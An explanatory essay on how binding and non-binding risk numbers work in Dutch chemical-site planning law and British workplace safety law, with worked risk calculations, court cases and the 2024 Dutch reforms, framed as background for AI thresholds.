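# Binding Risk Limits and Non-Binding Risk Guidance in Safety Regulation, and What They Suggest for AI Thresholds

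## What risk numbers measure and how they can bind

A risk criterion is a number against which a regulator judges whether a dangerous activity is safe enough. Regulators use such numbers for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, cancer-causing pollutants, rocket launches and aircraft, and often express them as a chance of death per year. The figures are similar across fields, but their legal effect differs widely. Dutch law forbids new homes near a chemical plant where the yearly risk of death exceeds one in a million. British safety regulators publish levels of tolerable risk as guidance on a more general legal duty, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals for reactors are statements of policy. Legislators and AI companies have begun to write thresholds for AI, some in law and some in voluntary policies, and they too must decide how firmly a number should bind.

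### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly probability that a hazard kills a person at a stated place or in a stated job. Analysts can map it by drawing contours around a site that join points of equal risk. The usual benchmark is a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan 2008), a Delft thesis on Dutch industrial and flood safety, compares this with the death rate in the age group least likely to die and finds it is about 1% of that rate. According to research that Jongejan cites, the benchmark goes back to two cancer researchers who proposed one in ten million as a figure for negligible risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later chose one in a million, and its use spread.

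Societal risk is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Analysts usually plot this frequency against N, which gives the FN curve. The Dutch term is group risk, and in a municipal notice in the Gemeenteblad (2026) it covers accidents with ten or more deaths. A separate measure is necessary because a site that poses a low risk to each neighbour could still kill hundreds of them at once.

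### How a calculation produces the figure

Both measures come out of a quantitative risk assessment, a calculation from accident frequencies, the spread of the harm and the chance of death. RIVM's *Framework for the adjustment of the quantitative risk assessment methodology*, from the Dutch national institute for public health and the environment, breaks the method into release scenarios, failure frequencies, safety measures and the probabilities of later events. For each scenario the analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of the release by the chance that the harm reaches a given spot and by the chance that it kills a person standing there. Adding up all the scenarios gives the individual risk at that spot:

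individual risk = sum over scenarios of (release frequency × chance of exposure × chance of death if exposed)

An illustrative plant has a single accident scenario. A tank of toxic gas fails once in 100,000 years, the wind blows towards a particular house one time in ten, and a person at the house who breathes the gas has a 50% chance of dying. The individual risk at the house is 0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 in 10 million per year, which is half the limit of one in a million.

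A second analyst might find a failure frequency of 3 in 100,000 more credible for the same tank. The calculated risk would then be 1.5 in a million, and the house would fail the limit even though the tank, the wind and the house had not changed.

The same plant shows why societal risk needs its own measure. The gas reaches the houses downwind once in a million years (0.00001 × 0.1). If 40 people live there and half of them die, the plant has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills 20. Jongejan gives the Dutch yardstick for an accident with N deaths as a frequency of 10⁻³/N² per year. For 20 deaths that is 2.5 in a million, so the plant is below it. If a developer then adds homes until 400 people live downwind, the individual risk at each house stays the same, but the accident would kill 200. The yardstick for 200 deaths is 2.5 in 100 million per year, and the plant's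 frequency is 40 times that.

### Whoever fixes the method partly fixes the result

A factor of three is small next to the disagreements between real analysts. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared analyses of the same ammonia storage plant by seven expert teams from across Europe. Their estimates of how often one ten-inch pipe would rupture ranged from 2 in 100 million to 4 in 10,000 per year, a factor of 20,000. Part of the gap came from ordinary modelling choices. One team assumed that the pipe was in use for 8,000 hours a year, and another assumed 20. Five teams produced risk contours that could be compared, and the average distance from the plant to the one-in-a-million contour ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres. The choice of team could therefore have doubled the no-build distance under a one-in-a-million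 limit.

The teams did agree fairly well on which accidents were the most and least likely, so the method is more dependable for ranking hazards than for testing one site against a fixed number. They also came from countries with different analytical traditions, and results within a single country might vary less. But a separate Dutch benchmark in 2001 found that consultants using different software reached significantly different answers, which worried the authorities. *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method* (Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues, 2013) reports that the government then wrote one manual and one program, Safeti-NL, into the regulations, because under a binding limit any change in the calculation involved large sums of money.

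That step removed most of the variation between consultants, but somebody still had to choose the inputs. RIVM's *Toepassingsgebied, uitgangspunten en beperkingen van het Rekenvoorschrift Omgevingsveiligheid en Safeti-NL* (2026), a note on the scope and limits of the method, lists several premises as policy choices or as choices that science cannot settle. The calculation counts deaths within two or three weeks of exposure and leaves out later cancers. It assumes a person who is outdoors day and night, all year, and whose clothing gives no protection against heat, although the average resident is indoors about 90% of the time. It ignores sabotage and uses three scenarios to represent everything that can go wrong with a storage tank. The outdoor assumption generally raises the calculated risk, while leaving out cancer and sabotage lowers it. A Dutch "one in a million" depends on these conventions,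 so a comparison with a British or American figure has to allow for them.

Small revisions to the calculation can matter a lot near the limit. Uijt de Haag and colleagues point out that, because the model has so few scenarios, the calculated risk may hardly change over hundreds of metres, so a slight increase in a failure frequency can push the contour a long way out. When the government planned to move to a new version of the Safeti-NL software, consultants recalculated the risk for a sample of 59 companies. RIVM's *Consequentieonderzoek Safeti-NL versie 9.2* (2024) reports that the contours grew at 19 of them. At one company, the new software alone created a possible breach by placing a building that the law classes as vulnerable inside the one-in-a-million contour.

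### Six degrees of legal force

A risk number's legal force depends on how the law words it. A Dutch transport decree in the Staatsblad (2013), the official gazette, uses one in a million per year in two ways in a single sentence. The number is a limit value that the authority must observe for homes and other vulnerable buildings, and a guide value that the authority must take into account for less vulnerable ones.

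The table lists six degrees of binding force, from firmest to loosest. Details differ between countries, and some risk numbers used in practice fall between two rows.

| Degree | Who may depart from it | Who can enforce it | What a court reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in a statute | Only the legislature, unless the statute contains an exception | The regulator, and usually anyone entitled to challenge a permit | Whether the permit, plan or operator meets the number; rarely the number itself |
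| Limit in a regulation | The body that made the regulation, by amending it; officials deciding a case only under a written exception | The regulator and challengers, as with a statute | Compliance, and also whether the statute allowed the number and the regulator followed the proper procedure |
| Presumptive limit | The regulator, in a particular case, if it explains why | The regulator in ordinary cases; challengers can attack an unexplained departure | Whether the reasons justify the departure |
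| Policy goal | The agency that adopted it | Nobody directly | Whether the agency's decision has a sound basis in the statute and the evidence |
| Guidance to inspectors | Inspectors, as far as their managers allow; operators who meet the underlying duty in another way | Managers, against their own staff | Whether the operator met the underlying duty, or whether the guidance is really a binding rule |
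| Screening value | Anyone using it, with an explanation | Nobody; an exceedance prompts a closer look | The later decision about the site |

A number in a statute or regulation is a binding limit, which a permit, plan or operator may not exceed unless the law itself provides an exception. Dutch planning law has a fixed phrase for this, *in acht nemen*. IPLO, the Dutch government's information point on environmental and planning law, explains in *Instructieregel* that an authority simply has to comply with a rule worded this way. Britain has comparable duties. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* gives the dose limits for ionising radiation at work as an example of an absolute duty. Holmes, an official of the Health and Safety Executive (the British workplace safety regulator), wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

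In Dutch law, the closest equivalent to a presumptive limit is the instruction *rekening houden met*, "take into account". A municipality may allow a less vulnerable building inside the one-in-a-million contour, but IPLO says the municipality needs good reasons and must explain them properly. *Infographic Instructieregels Bkl*, from the legal publisher Schulinck, links this requirement to the general duty of Dutch authorities to give reasons for their decisions. A court can then review those reasons, so a municipality that exceeds the number may well win if it has explained its decision carefully, but should lose if it has given no explanation.

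When a risk number is a policy goal, courts cannot review the number itself. The leading American case is the D.C. Circuit's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company, Petitioner, v. Federal Power Commission* (1974), about a federal policy for rationing natural gas during a shortage. According to LexPlug's summary, *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Federal Power Commission*, a general statement of policy announces an agency's tentative intentions and creates no binding norm. The agency can therefore issue one without the public notice and comment that a regulation requires, and an opponent cannot challenge it as a final order. But the agency cannot treat the policy as settling a later case.

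A judgment reproduced in Open Casebook's *Non-Legislative Rules* sets out two criteria that American courts have used to tell a policy statement from a binding rule, whatever the document is labeled. The criteria are whether the document imposes rights or obligations with present effect, and whether it genuinely leaves the agency free to use its discretion.

Guidance to inspectors is hard to assess under that second test, because an agency has good reasons to want its staff to behave consistently. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, in the *Yale Law Journal*, proposes that courts distinguish between guidance that binds an agency's own employees and guidance that binds outsiders. The question is different in Britain, where the operator already has a binding duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" (regulators usually call this ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable").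 The guidance helps an inspector judge whether the operator has done enough. Holmes writes that the results of a risk assessment should "inform rather than dictate" the decision.

Screening values have the least force. At hazardous waste sites, a chemical concentration in soil, air or water above the EPA's *Regional Screening Levels (RSLs)* may warrant further investigation. The user's guide states that the levels are not cleanup standards, that the guide itself creates no binding rules, and that officials who choose another approach should document it.

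### Erosion and hardening

A risk criterion can lose its protective effect even if it formally remains in place. Erosion here means weakening a criterion by raising the number, changing the calculation, narrowing the scope, granting exemptions, or not enforcing it.

Raising the limit is the easiest change to detect because the text of the rule changes. A change in the calculation is much harder for an outsider to see. In the illustrative plant, a regulator who wanted to let a failing house pass could leave the limit alone and cut the assumed failure frequency from 3 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. Leaving the calculation unchanged can have a similar effect. RIVM reports that the responsible Dutch ministry does not immediately require the use of some new scientific insights, because they could disrupt land-use plans or force action at existing sites. The official calculation can therefore lag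 behind the best available one. Where the newer science would give a higher risk, residents get less protection than one would expect from the legal limit.

Dutch policy also narrowed in scope. In the 1980s it capped the annual risk from each activity at one in a million and from all activities together at one in 100,000. According to RIVM, officials assumed that nobody lived near more than ten sources, so they tested only the cap for single activities, and later regulations dropped the combined cap. A house surrounded by twenty plants, each just within the limit, could now face a total annual risk of nearly two in 100,000 without any breach.

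Lauridsen and colleagues list Dutch criteria that allowed existing installations ten times the individual risk of new ones. An exemption like this may be part of the original bargain, but it becomes erosion if later decisions widen it or keep extending its deadline. Departures from guidance values are expected if they come with stated reasons, but a run of departures all in the same direction is a warning sign. Non-enforcement does not appear in the text or the calculation, so the evidence has to come from permits, inspections and penalties.

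Hardening is the opposite drift, in which people come to treat a guidance value as a requirement. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, legal scholar Parrillo's empirical study of American agencies and industries, starts from the complaint that agencies follow their guidance rigidly and so press companies to do the same. This may happen because an inspector who applies the published number has little to explain, and a company may find it cheaper to meet that number than to argue for another. Apparently to prevent hardening, the EPA warns users that its removal management levels, which help identify contamination that may need prompt removal, are not "de facto cleanup standards". Hardening can improve safety, but it also produces a requirement that has not gone through the procedure for making one.

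### Two ways to survive in court

A risk number can hold up in court in two ways, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the other. A court may uphold the number when an opponent challenges it directly, for instance by arguing that the regulator had no power to set it or lacked adequate evidence for it. A court may also use the number to decide disputes about particular sites, so that a neighbour or an operator wins or loses because the risk is above or below it.

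A policy goal may never lose a direct challenge because no court will hear one, but it may also never settle a dispute about a site. Even a valid binding limit can settle very little if each side's expert uses a different failure frequency. The Dutch decision to prescribe the method therefore matters as much as the decision to prescribe the limit. According to RIVM, one aim was to move arguments about whether the method was correct from individual permit applications to the national level. Uijt de Haag and colleagues found that discussions between authorities and operators had decreased. They work for the institute that maintains the method, but the mechanism is plausible because the regulations now allow no departure from the prescribed failure frequencies. In a Dutch permit case, the owner of the illustrative tank could not save the project by bringing an expert who preferred a failure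 frequency of 1 in 100,000 to the prescribed 3 in 100,000.

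## Dutch law: a binding limit for individuals and a guide value for mass-casualty accidents

From 2004 to the end of 2023, a Dutch municipality that planned homes near a chemical plant had to apply two risk numbers. The yearly risk of death at each home could not exceed one in a million. The government also published a number for accidents that kill many people at once, but a municipality could exceed it if it explained why. Because the same officials applied both numbers to the same sites, the Netherlands allows a closer comparison of a binding limit with a guidance value than two countries or two industries would. The individual limit is still in force, but the number for large accidents has not been part of the rules since 1 January 2024.

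### From LPG stations to national policy

The Netherlands regulated where dangerous businesses could stand long before it had numerical risk criteria. In 1807 a ship carrying gunpowder blew up in Leiden and killed more than 150 people. According to Jongejan, this led Louis Napoleon, then the country's ruler, to issue a decree on the licensing and siting of hazardous establishments. Numerical criteria came in the 1980s with liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), a motor fuel that many filling stations sold in built-up areas. The government developed its group-risk formula for those stations. In 1989 it presented parliament with *Premises for Risk Management*, the policy document that became the basis for the later law. It then extended the LPG formula to all large chemical sites, including refineries, but an attempt to apply it to airports failed.

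The strictness of the criteria came from weighing costs against benefits, and the state bore most of the costs. Jongejan infers that the result was at least roughly sensible, since the money came from a special budget and Dutch coalition politics depends on broad agreement, though he admits that this evidence is circumstantial. According to a former senior official he cites, every industry got the same group-risk formula because politicians thought it unfeasible to give any of them a looser criterion than the one already designed for LPG stations.

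The 1989 policy also set a lower level, an individual risk of one in 100 million per year, below which risk was considered negligible and needed no further reduction. Later policy dropped this level, and it is not among the limit and guide values of the 2004 decree. Below the limit, only a general principle remained that risk should be as low as reasonably achievable. Jongejan found that this principle had little practical effect. Plant owners were reluctant to reduce risk further than the law required because they gained little from doing so, and municipalities were reluctant to give up building land for larger safety zones.

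On 13 May 2000 a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede and killed more than 20 people. Jongejan recalls the public's anger on learning that such a business stood in a densely populated area. The disaster made it more urgent to turn the risk policy into law. The environment ministry (VROM) published a draft, *Ontwerp-besluit vaststelling milieukwaliteitseisen voor externe veiligheid van inrichtingen*, in February 2002, and the government adopted the final decree on 27 May 2004. The decree would not have covered the Enschede depot, because it excludes businesses that mainly store or process fireworks, which have a separate decree.

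### What the 2004 decree made binding

Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), or Bevi, covers sites with large stocks of dangerous substances, some railway yards, LPG stations, warehouses with more than 10,000 kg of packaged dangerous goods, and refrigeration plants with more than 400 kg of ammonia. An authority must apply the risk number when it gives a site a permit, and again when it adopts a land-use plan for the surroundings. Either control would be weak alone, because housing can later be built next to a plant that was safely isolated when it got its permit.

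The number is one in a million per year throughout, but its force depends on who is at risk.

| Type of building | Examples in the decree | Force of the one-in-a-million value |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Most homes; schools, hospitals and nursing homes; offices and hotels over 1,500 square metres; campsites where more than 50 people stay for several days | Limit value: the authority must observe it |
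| Less vulnerable | Scattered homes, at most two per hectare; smaller offices, hotels and shops; restaurants; sports halls, swimming pools and playgrounds; business premises | Guide value: the authority must take it into account |

Under the decree, borderline cases depend on how long people stay, how many are usually there, and how well they could get themselves to safety. Weaker legal protection makes sense for a sports hall, which people leave after an hour, but is harder to defend for a farmhouse. Someone who lives there has the same chance of dying as someone in a row of houses at the same distance from the plant, but is less protected because the neighbours are further away. The number of neighbours is relevant to group risk, so the definition of a vulnerable building brings some group-risk thinking into the individual limit.

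The law allowed exceptions to the binding limit. An authority could approve a plan for vulnerable buildings at a risk of up to one in 100,000 if it attached conditions, or changed the plant's permit, so that the risk would fall below one in a million within three years. It could also draw a safety contour around an industrial area. The limit then applied along the contour, and the authority could allow vulnerable buildings inside it only if they had a functional link with the area or its hazardous businesses.

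Some common hazards required no risk calculation. An LPG station with a throughput below 1,500 cubic metres a year, for example, had to keep a fixed distance set by the minister. Some municipalities seem to have applied this distance more strictly than national law required. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for planning disputes, quotes one such zoning plan in *Uitspraak 201705250/1/R1*. The plan's LPG safety zone bars both vulnerable and less vulnerable buildings, unless they belong to the station. Under the decree, the municipality could have allowed less vulnerable buildings after weighing the risk. If the zone matched the national distance, this was a small case of hardening, because the municipality had turned a guide value into a prohibition.

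### Clearing the existing breaches

Because a limit on new decisions does not protect people who already live too close to a plant, the decree also required authorities to end existing breaches. They could do this by changing or withdrawing the plant's permit or by changing the land-use plan. They had three years to deal with vulnerable buildings where the risk exceeded one in 100,000, and until 1 January 2010 to meet the one-in-a-million limit. As with the three-year exception for new plans, the law tolerated risks up to ten times the normal limit for a fixed period.

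Jongejan describes a dedicated government budget for removing the bottlenecks that the new zoning rules created. He gives no total, but individual deals suggest how expensive it can be to separate people from a hazard. Regular chlorine transport by rail ended in 2006, after the government paid the chemical company Akzo Nobel 65 million euros to relocate its chlorine production. Dordrecht, where trains carry dangerous goods through the town, received a subsidy of 6 million euros to strengthen its emergency services, but the restrictions on building near the track remained. Both deals concerned transport, which had separate rules, so neither is a cost of the decree itself.

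The largest continuing cost is probably the land that municipalities cannot build on because of a plant's risk contour. Plant owners do not have to pay for this land, though the government considered charging them for it in 2004. Jongejan opposed the charge. He argued that the government had chosen how strict the zoning rules should be on the assumption that owners would not pay, so it could not sensibly change who paid without also reconsidering the strictness of the rules.

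### The group-risk guide value

For accidents that kill many people at once, the Dutch had a second guide value, the *oriëntatiewaarde*. It should not be confused with the guide value for less vulnerable buildings, which concerns individual risk. The guide frequency for N or more deaths at a chemical site is the yardstick from the earlier example of the gas tank:

F(N) = 0.001 / N² per year

The decree defines group risk in terms of accidents with at least 10, 100 or 1,000 deaths, for which the formula gives the following values.

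| Deaths (N) | Guide frequency per year | Equivalent to once in | Frequency × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 10 million years | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion years | 0.000001 |

Because the formula squares N, an accident that is ten times as deadly has to be a hundred times as rare. The product of frequency and deaths, shown in the last column, therefore falls by a factor of ten from row to row. It would stay the same if the formula treated all deaths alike. The government was thus willing to accept far fewer expected deaths from very large accidents than from smaller ones. Jongejan points out that the cost-benefit analyses in Dutch flood policy, by contrast, give each death the same weight however many people die together.

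How strict a criterion is also depends on the unit it applies to. The transport criterion was 0.01/N² per year for each kilometre of a route, ten times the frequency that the formula allowed a single chemical plant. Ten kilometres of railway that just met the criterion could therefore have a combined accident frequency a hundred times that allowed for the plant.

A municipality could exceed the guide value, but it had to account for the group risk in the reasons for its decision. The decree required those reasons to state how many people were in the affected area, how large the group risk was and, if a plant was changing, how much the change contributed to it. The authority also had to consider measures to reduce the risk, according to Omgevingsweb's table of the old and new rules, *Inhoudelijke veranderingen externe veiligheid* (2020). The regional fire and emergency service had a right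 to advise. The duty to account for group risk applied even below the guide value, and Jongejan notes that in practice the stricter test was often whether group risk would increase at all.

Authorities often neglected this duty. In Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Kamerbrief aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), a set of internal notes, officials at the infrastructure ministry wrote that only specialists could understand the group-risk calculations and that local administrators mostly did not explain how they had weighed the result. The ministry had some interest in stressing the system's faults because it was about to replace it, but it was also responsible for the system and was in effect admitting a failure. A guide value that works only through the duty to give reasons has little force if most authorities give no reasons and nobody takes them to court.

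### When someone did go to court

Amsterdam learned this in the Hamerkwartier, an industrial district on the north bank of the IJ where the city wants to build 6,000 to 6,500 homes. The first plan provided for about 350 homes and a primary school. Albemarle, which makes catalysts for oil refineries, has a factory about 150 metres from the nearest planned homes. It feared that its new neighbours would restrict its operations and challenged the plan at the Council of State. Soer and Sillevis Smitt (2024) published the ruling with commentary.

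Albemarle could not rely on the individual limit, because by the city's account the one-in-a-million contour stayed close to the factory fence, so it argued from group risk instead. The company said that its tankers deliver a toxic nickel powder in bulk, that an accident could release a cloud of it, and that the city was about to put many more people in the cloud's path without calculating how much the group risk would rise. The city replied that under the existing permit the plan area lay outside the zone a toxic cloud could affect. If the factory expanded, the city said, expert judgement was enough to conclude that the calculated risk would not increase, given the distance and the limited number of new residents. The city had also required the new buildings to have mechanical ventilation that people could operate by hand.

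The court sided with Albemarle on this point in March 2024. It found that the city council lacked complete and correct information when it adopted the plan and did not explicitly weigh the interests at stake. It also found that the council paid too little attention to the increase in group risk and to the fact that this risk already exceeded the guide value, especially since the district was changing from industry to housing.

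The city therefore lost partly because of a guide value it was free to exceed, which the court used as a published benchmark for judging how much explanation the city owed. But the guide value offered only procedural protection. With a proper calculation and good reasons, the city could in principle approve the same homes at the same risk, which it could never do for homes inside the one-in-a-million contour.

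The binding limit affected the same case without a judge having to enforce it. Albemarle had planned 120 extra bulk deliveries of the powder a year, but told the court that it had cut its permit application to 90 because at 120 the risk contours would have covered a site zoned for a hotel. When a ruling in September 2022 required the city to reconsider the hotel zoning, the company decided to go back to 120. A clear limit may produce few rulings because companies adjust their plans to comply with it, and a count of court cases would then underestimate its effect.

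The best-known Dutch safety ruling of these years, on gas extraction in Groningen, involved a risk norm that existed only as policy. Decades of extraction had caused earthquakes, and the government had adopted an advisory committee's norm of one in 100,000 per year for a person's risk of dying in a collapsing building. This was ten times as lenient as the limit near chemical plants. On 15 November 2017 the Council of State annulled the minister's decision to allow extraction of 21.6 billion cubic metres a year. It held that the minister had not adequately explained why this amount was acceptable when the risk to residents was so uncertain, and had not properly examined how the country could reduce its demand for the gas. It gave the minister a year to make a new decision and let extraction continue at the same level in the meantime.

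In both cases the government lost because of gaps in its reasoning. Having to justify its decisions is a real constraint on the government, but it depends on an opponent with the money and expertise to show what is missing. In Amsterdam the opponent was a chemical company with lawyers and risk consultants, which raised the safety of future residents largely because it did not want them living next door.

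### Precision, models and cost

The most obvious criticism of these numbers is that they are more precise than anyone's knowledge of the risks. No accident record can show whether a plant will kill 1,000 people once in a billion years or once in 50 million. The prescribed software and manual ensure equal treatment by applying the same method, with the same errors, to every plant, but they do not make the risk contours more accurate.

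The Hamerkwartier case shows that a calculation can follow a prescribed method and still lack its most important input. To calculate deaths from a toxic cloud, an analyst needs a formula that converts a dose of the substance into a probability of death. None existed for Albemarle's nickel powder, so the company's consultants used a standard example substance and acknowledged that the true risk could be higher or lower. RIVM checked the calculation and found that they had modelled the accident correctly. Later the company itself argued that the generic formula was not representative and that the city should have waited for a specific one.

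Jongejan's main criticism is economic and concerns the group-risk formula. He believes the formula is meant to stop society from accepting too many large accidents, so it should balance the cost of prevention against the benefit. Prevention costs much more at some sites than at others, so a single formula for filling stations and refineries will be too strict for some sites and too lenient for others. He thinks people defend the uniform formula because they confuse efficiency with fairness.

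He is less critical of a uniform limit on individual risk. If people suffer far more from a very high personal risk than from a moderate one, even his own utilitarian approach can justify a limit that nobody may exceed. On this argument, the Dutch were right to make the individual limit binding and the group value flexible. But he reports that experts disagree about whether the individual limit changes much. Some believe that industry standards would keep these risks very low anyway, while others expect that the risks would rise sharply without a limit.

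A limit can also become a target. In 2005 the LPG industry agreed with the government to put a heat-resistant coating on its tanker trucks, which makes the tanks less likely to explode in a fire. This shrank the risk contours around filling stations, so municipalities could build closer to the pumps. Jongejan calls this a free lunch for local government. No individual's risk rose above the legal limit of one in a million, but more people could now live within reach of the same explosion. Only the group-risk rules could have prevented that, and municipalities could override them.

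The calculations are cheap by comparison. The ministry estimates that a consultant charges 3,000 to 7,000 euros for each one, and that an official needs about 20 hours to check it, which costs another 2,600 to 3,000 euros.

### What changed in 2024

The Environment and Planning Act (*Omgevingswet*) replaced most Dutch planning and environmental law on 1 January 2024. The individual limit kept its value and legal force. The guide value for less vulnerable buildings is now called a standard value but has the same legal force. The new rules are stricter in one respect, the safety distance for hazardous activities that do not need a permit. The old rules measured this distance to the nearest vulnerable or less vulnerable building. According to Omgevingsweb, the new rules measure it to the edge of the operator's own site wherever possible, so that the risk stays within the site. Lawful existing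 activities are exempt.

The group-risk guide value did not survive. In its place came attention areas, which show where people inside a building may not be safe in an accident unless someone takes extra measures. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a fact sheet from the Dutch public safety institute, gives their boundaries:

- A fire attention area extends to the distance at which heat radiation has fallen to 10 kilowatts per square metre, about ten times strong sunlight.
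- An explosion attention area extends to 35 kilowatts per square metre for an exploding tank of liquefied gas, or to a pressure wave of 10 kilopascals for other explosions.
- A toxic cloud attention area depends on the concentration of the substance and the time for which people indoors would breathe it.

These boundaries mark how far an accident's effects reach, regardless of how often it happens. Jongejan distinguishes countries that base safety zones on the effects of an accident, such as Germany, from those that base them on risk, such as the Netherlands and Britain. With attention areas, the Dutch moved to an effects-based approach for group risk while keeping a risk-based limit for individuals.

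A municipality may build in an attention area. Since the reform, it must still take group risk into account but no longer has to draw the curve or compare it with a guide value. The reform also added a binding requirement for schools, hospitals and similar buildings, whose occupants are least able to escape. If a municipality allows one in a fire or explosion attention area, it must designate the location as one where stricter construction rules apply to new buildings. It can choose not to do this for ordinary homes and offices.

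The ministry argues for the change on the grounds that some useful measures had no effect on the calculated group risk, such as turning a building so that its escape routes lead away from the hazard or giving fire engines a better approach road. With a map of attention areas, planners can consider such measures early, when they may cost nothing.

Before the Act took effect, industry, the provinces and the municipalities tried to shrink the new areas by cutting them off where the individual risk falls below one in 100 million per year, which the 1989 policy had called negligible. They argued that planners should concentrate on risks that matter. Officials advised against the change because an authority needs to know how far even an unlikely accident can reach, and the junior minister agreed. Industry also wanted the toxic cloud model to assume the ventilation rate of an ordinary home, but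 the ministry adopted RIVM's proposal for a higher rate, which suits schools and hospitals and makes the areas larger. The ministry kept an earlier concession that, for building plans, ends a toxic cloud attention area at 1,500 metres even when the calculated distance is greater.

Municipalities now have more freedom, but some are unsure they want it. Municipalities in the Utrecht region asked their joint environmental service, ODRU, for a common policy that would preserve the existing level of protection. ODRU argues that residents and developers across the region should be treated equally, and that advisers should not have to work with 15 local policies. The policy is not binding until a municipality adopts it. A resident elsewhere who objects to new homes can still challenge a municipality's reasons, as Albemarle did, but can no longer cite a national number that the plan exceeds.

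The difference in legal force does not fully explain why the individual limit was kept and the group-risk value was dropped. Group risk was also harder to calculate, impossible to draw as a single line on a map, and difficult to explain to a town council. Those problems might have led to its removal even if it had been binding, perhaps sooner, since developers would have had more reason to fight it. Still, when the ministry found that administrators were not using the group-risk value, it could drop the number and keep the duty to consider the risk. Dropping the individual limit would have meant openly allowing homes where the law had forbidden them.

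### Draft exemptions from the individual limit

The individual limit has gaps, and the government is preparing to add more. The new Act lets a municipality designate a risk area, the successor to the safety contour of 2004, where hazardous businesses can cluster. The one-in-a-million limit applies along the area's boundary, and the municipality can keep vulnerable buildings out or allow only those that the area needs. It also does not have to consider group risk inside the area.

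The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's draft decree, *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid*, would state that the individual limit and the standard value do not apply when an authority decides on a permit for a hazardous activity inside a risk area. The ministry presents this as a correction, because two other articles already contain the same exemption. It also wants to make clear that a municipality may designate a risk area for a single business. The change is modest, because only people in buildings inside the risk area would lose protection. How this affects them depends on how strictly municipalities judge which buildings the area needs.

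This is not yet law. The 2026 text still has blanks for the Council of State's advice and the results of the public consultation, and the ministry hopes to bring it into force on 1 July 2027.

The draft would leave two other exemptions in place. The individual limit does not apply to land alongside certain tunnels on routes for dangerous goods, or to buildings along the national transport network that were already there in July 2015. Near the tunnels, the draft would also end the duty to impose stricter construction rules on new schools and hospitals, because the ministry considers the tunnel itself enough protection against fire and explosion.

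The draft makes bigger changes to the rules that leave municipalities a choice, while keeping the figure of one in a million unchanged. It introduces toxic cloud attention areas along the national transport network and sets their width at 300 metres, although the ministry calculates that a cloud could have serious effects at 4,000 metres or more. At a width of 4,000 metres, much of the country would fall inside an attention area, and almost every building plan would need an extra assessment. The draft would also end the automatic fire-safety construction rules along 271 stretches of road and 51 of railway, and let municipalities decide whether ordinary new buildings there need them.

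## British workplace safety law: a binding duty with guidance numbers

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", both to their workers and to members of the public whom their work may affect. It sets no numerical limit like the Dutch one. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publishes figures for tolerable risk, but only to help apply that duty. An employer whose workers do dangerous work can therefore comply at a risk of one in 5,000 per year if no further precaution is reasonable. Neglecting a cheap precaution can break the law even when the risk is one in ten million per year.

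### From the Sizewell B inquiry to three levels

The figures go back to a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. In 1986 its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate from nuclear power. According to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), officials had until then tended to leave questions about the size of industrial risks to experts, some of whom thought that most people only wanted to believe there was no risk. Layfield wanted a published document that the public, experts and Parliament could comment on.

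HSE published the first version in 1988 and invited comments. A second inquiry, into a new reactor at Hinkley Point, then examined the document closely, and HSE revised it in 1992. The paper distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" risks. People are prepared to take an acceptable risk more or less as it is, but they live with a tolerable one for some benefit and expect somebody to keep it under review and reduce it further where possible.

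HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended this approach from nuclear power to all the work HSE regulates. It gives three risk levels for individuals and one for large accidents.

| Yearly risk | Applies to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | A worker | Above this, unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups |
| 1 in 10,000 | A member of the public who bears the risk "in the wider interest of society" | Above this, unacceptable |
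| 1 in 1 million | Workers and the public | Below this, broadly acceptable |
| 1 in 5,000 | An accident that kills 50 or more people at one major industrial site | Above this, intolerable |

The upper levels are lenient. A worker who faced a risk of one in 1,000 every year for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of dying on the job. The actual yearly death rate in 1999/2000 was much lower, at about one in 13,000 in farming and forestry and one in 21,000 in construction. HSE admits that these limits "rarely bite", because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control and most industries do much better.

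The British level for large accidents comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers decided that the risk from a cluster of industrial plants was just tolerable after improvements. For an accident with 50 deaths, the old Dutch guide value is one in 2.5 million per year, 500 times stricter than the British level. The two numbers had different purposes, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to differences in method.

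HSE describes all these criteria as "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense". An activity above the upper level must change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it, so the level works much like a presumptive limit. The document is mainly an account of how HSE makes its own decisions, which HSE clarified in 2001 after consultation showed that many employers wanted to copy its approach. The clarification may not have had much effect, since *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a paper by the safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, reports that industry uses the document widely.

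HSE also uses a yearly risk of one in a million when it advises local authorities on new housing near chemical plants. In 2001 it did not object on safety grounds below that figure, advised against significant developments above ten in a million, and looked more closely at cases in between. At a risk of two in a million, a Dutch municipality has to refuse ordinary housing, whereas a British local authority might receive no objection from HSE, and any objection would only be advice.

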